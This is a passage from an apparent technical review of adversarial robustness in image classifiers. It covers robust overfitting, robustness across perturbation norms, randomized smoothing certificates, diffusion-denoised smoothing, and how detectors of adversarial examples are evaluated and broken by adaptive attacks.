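Some of these errors come from training for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training and tracked the network's accuracy on attacked test images. They lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images was still falling.

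As training continued, the network became more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried.

| Data set | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
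| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figure fluctuated by about nine points over the last few passes, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain. With ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the drop was only 2.7 points.

Robust overfitting is a different problem from catastrophic overfitting. It develops more slowly and also affects PGD training and TRADES. It is surprising because ordinary networks can usually memorise their training images without getting worse on new ones.

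The simplest remedy is to keep the weights from the best point in training. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights, smoother learning-rate schedules and several kinds of data augmentation, but none of these clearly beat stopping early. Additional unlabeled images sometimes did, though the results varied a lot from one pass to the next. (They picked the best point using the test images themselves, which makes the peak figures slightly too favorable.)

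Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent progress after 2017. PGD training stopped at the right time reached 56.8% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% originally reported for TRADES against the same kind of attack. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, it fell to 49.4%. RobustBench lists their early-stopped PGD network at 53.42% under AutoAttack, slightly above TRADES and nine points above Mądry and colleagues' network. The early-stopped network is twice as wide as the other two, so the comparison isn't clean, but much of TRADES's lead over the original PGD training probably came from when training stopped.

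### Larger perturbations

Hou and Liu tested each of their ResNet-18 networks at several budgets, including some larger than the one used in training. The figures below are accuracies under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
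| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

The network trained at 2/255 loses 18 points of accuracy when the attacker's budget doubles to 4/255 and another 33 when it doubles again to 8/255. Its accuracy does not collapse as soon as the attack exceeds the training budget. At 4/255 it is only about four points behind the network trained at 8/255, but at 8/255 the gap is much wider.

None of this refutes the defense, because someone who trains at 2/255 claims robustness only to changes of up to two brightness levels. That claim should be judged by the 79.28% accuracy under attack at 2/255, or by the new figure if a better attack at that size lowers it.

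One can still reasonably object that the budget is too small, since a real attacker could use ten levels instead of eight if people wouldn't notice. This objection is to the threat model, and it applies equally to any other defense with the same budget.

The choice of budget also affects which network looks best. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks at a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places as the ℓ∞ budget changed. A single result at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence of how a network will compare with others at 4/255 or 12/255.

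### Other norms

Networks can also fail under changes that are small by a different measure, such as the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. With values from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker switch 12 of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values from one extreme to the other, or change all of them by about 1/255. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 never changes any value by more than 8/255, so it doesn't include the first kind of change.

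Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the same networks under three norms, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack used in training | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (one of the strongest networks) | 11.3% | 71.1% | 67.8% |
| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| ℓ2 (ResNet-18) | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

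Of the two ResNet-18 networks from the same project, the one trained with ℓ2 attacks was 13.5 points less robust under ℓ∞ attacks than the other, but almost 38 points more robust under ℓ1 attacks. Of the 12 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 11 had between 4.7% and 16.5% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. The twelfth had no robustness under any of the three norms, including ℓ∞.

The results on ImageNet are better. Five of the ten networks, all trained with ℓ∞ attacks, kept 34% to 41% accuracy under an ℓ1 budget of 40, while the other five kept less than 9%. Robustness to one norm can therefore carry over to another, but not reliably.

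### Warped and recolored images

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Some of the attacks are limited by one of the three norms. The others shift individual pixels slightly, warp the image elastically, change its colors pixel by pixel, alter its JPEG encoding, or stay within a limit on perceptual distance, a measure meant to match human judgments of similarity. The benchmark leaves out rotations of the whole image and uniform changes of hue, which Dai and colleagues consider weaker than attacks that adjust each pixel separately.

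Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compare each network with a ResNet-18 trained specifically against the attack in question:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of the tested network}}{\text{accuracy of the specialised network}}.$$

The score is the tested network's accuracy as a percentage of the specialised network's, so accuracies of 34% and 50% give a score of 68. The best average score over all 180 combinations of attack and strength was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was only 3.30. Since the specialised network's accuracy can't exceed 100%, even the network with the best worst-case score classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack, well below the 10% that random guessing would give.

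Attacks that move pixels did the most damage. Averaged over the 20 strengths, no network scored above 38.48 against elastic warping or above 50.35 against small pixel shifts. None of the 16 networks had been trained on all nine attack types, so these results concern attacks that the designers hadn't prepared for. The results are compatible with claims of ℓ∞ robustness but show how narrow those claims are.

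The methods that improve robustness to a single norm help only partly here. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same. Larger ResNets generally did worse than smaller ones. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and elastic warping caused the decline.

### Training against several kinds of attack

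Networks can be trained on several attack types at once to address this, though differences in data and training method can evidently matter more than the list of attacks. The leader in Dai and colleagues' average ranking was trained with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and has 88.87% clean accuracy. Second place went to a network of the same architecture trained only with ℓ2 attacks and a million synthetic images. Its average score was 2.3 points lower and its clean accuracy 2.9 points higher. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, the ResNet-18 trained only with ℓ2 attacks beat the network trained with all three norms under each of those norms.

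The loss in clean accuracy from training against the three norms is hard to isolate because the networks compared here come from separate projects. Without additional data, a WideResNet-28-10 trained against all three has 81.45% clean accuracy, about six points less than the same architecture had after ordinary PGD training in Wang and colleagues' experiments. With additional unlabeled images, the difference from a comparable ℓ∞-trained network on RobustBench is 0.8 points. A loss of one to six points is therefore a rough estimate.

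Protection against the worst of the nine attack types seems to require a larger loss of clean accuracy. The three networks with the best worst-case scores have clean accuracies between 71.58% and 72.47%, the lowest on the leaderboard and more than 20 points below an ordinary ResNet-18. Two were trained against perceptual-distance attacks, while the third was trained with a penalty on changes in its internal activity instead of the usual kind of adversarial examples. Each still misclassifies almost every image under the attack that works best against it.

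## Whether certified defenses or detectors avoid the problem

Robust accuracy measured by attack can fall when someone finds a better attack. A certified defense removes this uncertainty for some images with a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a defense classifies correctly with such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy that no future attack within the same threat model can reduce. Masked gradients can't inflate it, because the proof doesn't depend on searching for adversarial examples.

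Proofs of this kind are hard to get for large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that methods that decide exactly whether an adversarial example exists hadn't scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values. Faster methods compute a range that must contain each layer's output, but the ranges can be far too wide. For example, if x is between 0.4 and 0.6, x − x is always zero, but a method that bounds each x separately can only place the result between −0.2 and 0.2. A network can be trained to keep the ranges narrow. For a leading method of this type, its designers reported that many of the network's weights then became exactly zero, which limits what the network can learn.

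### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary "base" classifier $f$, and returns the most common class:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the change to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

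$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the output of $g$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "ship". In the worst case, the other 10% all belong to one rival class. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

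The proof asks how far an attack could reduce the 90%. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if $\delta$ is short compared with σ. Of all the base classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud "ship", the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Even for that classifier, the share of "ship" votes after the attack is

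$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

| Length of the perturbation | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible share of "ship" votes | 90% | 78% | 61% | 50% | 37% |

"Ship" keeps its majority under any perturbation of length up to 0.64, regardless of how the base classifier works internally. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these vote shares alone. A particular network may still be robust well beyond its certified radius, because its decision boundary is rarely the worst possible one.

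In practice nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so the defense estimates them:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower limit for the class's true share that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above 50%, use it as $p_A$ to compute the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

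With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the lower limit is about 89.7% and the radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also caps the radius at about 3.8σ, because the lower limit is only 99.993% even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can use a perturbation smaller than the certified radius to bring the vote close to even and force the classifier to abstain.

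### More noise, larger radius, lower accuracy

For a given vote share, the radius is proportional to σ, but more noise also hides the object and can reduce that share. If doubling σ from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced the share of "ship" votes from 90% to 70%, the radius would fall from 0.64 to 0.52. With more noise, the radius grows on images that remain recognisable, and the classifier starts to make mistakes on others. Cohen and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer residual network they trained on noisy images.

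| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

Most of the zeros come from the cap on the certified radius, which is about 0.95 at σ = 0.25, for example. Raising σ from 0.12 to 1.00 allows 14% of images to be certified at a radius of 1.5 but lowers clean accuracy by 36 points. On ImageNet, clean accuracy falls from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.00, while the share of images certified at a radius of 3.0 rises from zero to 12%.

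So the claim that stronger attacks will break a defense does not apply to this certified defense, but it still lowers clean accuracy. Even at the smallest noise level in the table, it loses more clean accuracy than adversarial training usually does. A survey, *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), cites several works that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness for smoothed models.

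Part of the loss comes from using the same σ for every image, although some images tolerate much more noise than others. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies σ between images and reports strong certified accuracy at both small and large radii, which no single noise level achieved. The method adds a modest amount of computation to ordinary smoothing, which already requires a lot.

### Diffusion denoisers and the best certified results

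A smoothed classifier works well only if its base classifier is accurate on noisy images, and ordinary pretrained networks classify such images poorly. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) therefore puts a denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier. The guarantee still holds because the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and the network together can serve as the base classifier.

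Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and trained nothing new for their main results. They ran the diffusion model for one step, which gives its best estimate of the clean image. Running all the steps produced a sharper image, but the classifier did worse on it. They attribute this to the additional steps, each of which adds fresh noise and makes the denoiser fill in details that partly determine what the image shows.

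The table compares ImageNet results at two radii. Clean accuracy differs between the radii because the larger one requires more noise.

| Method | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | Clean | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, trained on noisy images | 67% | 49% | 44% | 12% |
| Smoothing, adversarially trained | 65% | 56% | 40% | 20% |
| Custom denoiser | 60% | 33% | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser | 82.8% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 13.1% |

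The second row comes from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), which trained the base classifier on attacks against the smoothed classifier. The diffusion denoiser does much better at the small radius, partly because it uses a much larger classifier and more training data, but it does worse at the large radius.

The classifier used with the diffusion denoiser reaches 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet without smoothing. Smoothing lowers this by 5.8 points at the noise level used for a radius of 0.5 and by 28.6 points at the level used for a radius of 3.0. On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowers a classifier's accuracy from 97.9% to 91.2%, even after fine-tuning on denoised images, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is 65.5%. Certification on CIFAR-10 used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. At the reported speed of 825 copies a second on a data-centre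 processor, this takes about two minutes per image, or about two weeks for all 10,000 test images.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace part of the remaining loss to the denoiser, which misestimates how much of the image is noise and so gives the classifier images unlike those it was trained on. They use a procedure much like PGD to search for noise that makes this error as harmful as possible, then train the classifier on the results. They report the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adversarial training and certification therefore work well together, and improving one has repeatedly improved the other.

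The figures below show how much robustness a defense with a proof gives up compared with one that has only survived attacks. Two of the empirical and certified figures come from Tramèr (2021), *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. The other empirical figures come from RobustBench.

| Data set and budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack, adversarially trained networks |
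|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 65.5% | 76.4% (mean of 20 networks) |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 0.5 | 71.1% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 33% | 73.7% (best network) |

On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 norm, the certified classifier is about 11 points behind networks with nearly the same clean accuracy. On ImageNet it is ahead because its classifier is stronger than the adversarially trained one, which dates from 2019. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which most research on adversarial training uses, certified accuracy is less than half as high.

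Smoothing helps little against ℓ∞ attacks. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, but Cohen and colleagues could certify only 14% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. The guarantee also covers only the chosen norm, so warped or recolored images can fall outside it.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

People who argue against complete defenses usually end by recommending detectors. In 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* tested ten detectors from seven papers.

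Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. One doesn't know there is a detector, another knows everything about it, and a third knows how the defender trained it but has to train a copy to attack. Six of the detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against the attacker who didn't know about them. Against the attacker who knew everything, five gave no additional robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data sets. On CIFAR-10, every detector missed adversarial images that people couldn't tell from the originals.

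One detector adds an eleventh class, "adversarial", to an MNIST digit classifier and trains the network to put attacked images there. It recognised 98.5% of attacks when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who knew about the extra class ran the usual attack on the new network while avoiding that class. This succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 perturbation grew by only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

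Another detector is a separate network whose output $Z_D$ is positive when it considers an image adversarial. To fool both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner combined them into one with an additional class, whose score is

$$(Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j,$$

where $Z_F$ are the classifier's logits. If the largest logit is 10 and the detector outputs 0.2, the "adversarial" score is 12 and wins. At −0.5 it is only 5, and the image passes as normal. The attack can now treat the pair as an ordinary classifier and look for an image that gets the wrong label with an "adversarial" score below the top. It found one every time. The formula keeps the combined score on roughly the same scale as the other logits, and this matters, because more obvious ways of combining the two networks often made detectors look much stronger than they were.

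### The honeypot

Shan and colleagues proposed their honeypot as an alternative to adversarial training and gradient masking. They train a network to assign a particular wrong label to images that contain a chosen pattern, called a trapdoor. The trapdoor hardly affects ordinary images, but it creates an easy route to the wrong label that gradient-following attacks tend to find. The defender records the network's internal activity when the trapdoor is present and rejects any image that produces similar activity.

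They reported high detection rates against PGD, BPDA and other standard attacks. But their threat model hides the detector and the training data from the attacker, which gives the defender an advantage that a full white-box test would remove. Before publication, they and an outside collaborator developed tailored attacks that weakened the honeypot. Nicholas Carlini also published a partial break. The honeypot thus worked until someone designed an attack for it, the same problem its designers had criticized in other defenses.

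### How a detector can become a classifier

Detecting an attack sounds easier than undoing it. Tramèr proves that the difference is smaller than it seems. Call a detector robust on an image at distance ε if it accepts the clean image with the right label, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. From any such detector, one can build a classifier that is robust at ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts, return its label.
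2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of this one for any that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

Suppose the detector is robust at 8/255 and an attacker has moved an image by 4/255. If the detector rejects the result, the search covers every image within 4/255 of it. The clean original lies within that distance, so the search must find an accepted image. Any other accepted image it finds is at most 8/255 from the original, so its label must be right.

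The same reasoning underlies error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be converted into a detector robust at ε. That detector rejects an image whenever any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. This includes clean images near a decision boundary, so the detector's clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

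The search in step 2 is computationally intractable, so nobody could run it on a real network. Tramèr argues that the classifier would still be astonishing, because it needs no more training data than the detector did and researchers don't know how to get such robustness from more computation at prediction time alone. A claim that a detector is robust should therefore seem about as surprising as the same claim for a classifier at half the distance.

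He applied this test to 14 published detectors. The results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than any that existed. One had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best available had 30%. Another reportedly detected attacks on MNIST within a distance of 8.9, although the average digit is much closer than that to a digit from another class. An attacker could therefore replace one real digit with another, which the detector would have no basis for flagging.

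Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector. The reduction doesn't prove any particular claim false, since an unexpected breakthrough would look the same as a false claim. It also leaves detectors an advantage, because they may withstand twice the perturbation budget that classifiers can. Results for certified defenses, which weak attacks can't inflate, fit this well. On CIFAR-10, one certified detector has 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a certified classifier has 39% at 4/255. When the budgets double to 16/255 and 8/255, the figures are 32% and 33%.

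### The cost of rejecting ordinary images

A detector can leave the classifier's predictions unchanged and still make it less useful on clean images, because it rejects some of them. If a service receives a million images a day and 1,000 of them are attacks, a detector that catches every attack but has a 5% false-positive rate would raise 1,000 correct alarms and nearly 50,000 false ones. When Carlini and Wagner tried the two MNIST detectors described above on CIFAR-10, the detectors had to reject 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks.

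Tramèr counts every rejected clean image as an error, which makes detectors comparable with classifiers. This rule may be too strict for a system that can pass doubtful images to a person, but about right for one that has to act immediately.

The conflict between clean accuracy and robustness also carries over. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, a detector could reject every input on which the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. It would catch the attack, but it would also reject about 5% of clean inputs, so its clean and robust accuracy would both be about 95%, the same as for a classifier that uses only the strong feature. More generally, Tramèr's reduction implies that a limit on classifiers at some budget also applies to detectors at twice that budget. (His paper prints half the budget here, which appears to be a slip.)

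### A 2026 detector tested with adaptive attacks

The best case for detection comes from designers who attack their own detector directly. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the original classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on adversarial images that fool the classifier and are also designed to mislead the verifier. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's label a probability below a threshold, which is set to reject about 5% of clean images.

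They then attacked each detector with full knowledge of its rule, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows what share of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the detector.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Classifier's confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy (computed from all the logits) | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
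| Distance from normal internal activity | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

The four older kinds of detector stopped almost none of the attacks. The verifier stopped nearly half, and two other ℓ∞ attacks that it hadn't been trained on did no better against it. But an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 3.0 got past the verifier 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN. The same attack succeeded only 37.6% of the time on STL-10, probably because those photographs are larger, so the same budget allows a smaller change to each pixel.

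The verifier's robustness comes from adversarial training. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the adversarial images from its training in one CIFAR-10 test, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. Their other main technique, which makes the training images resemble the target class inside the network, improved the verifier's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 51.1% to 57.2%.

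This allows a direct comparison with adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 93.4% of clean images and the detector rejects 5.6%, so the system accepts and correctly labels at least 87.8%. An adversarially trained ResNet-18, the same type of network, has about 83% clean accuracy. If the attack fools the classifier on nearly every image and 57% of these attacks get past the detector, the system withstands attack on only about 40% of images, compared with 47% for the adversarially trained network under AutoAttack. The 40% may be too high, since each attack aimed at one predetermined wrong label and a real attacker could try all nine. On these figures, the detector gains roughly five points on clean images and loses at least seven under attack. A defender could make much the same trade by training against a smaller budget.
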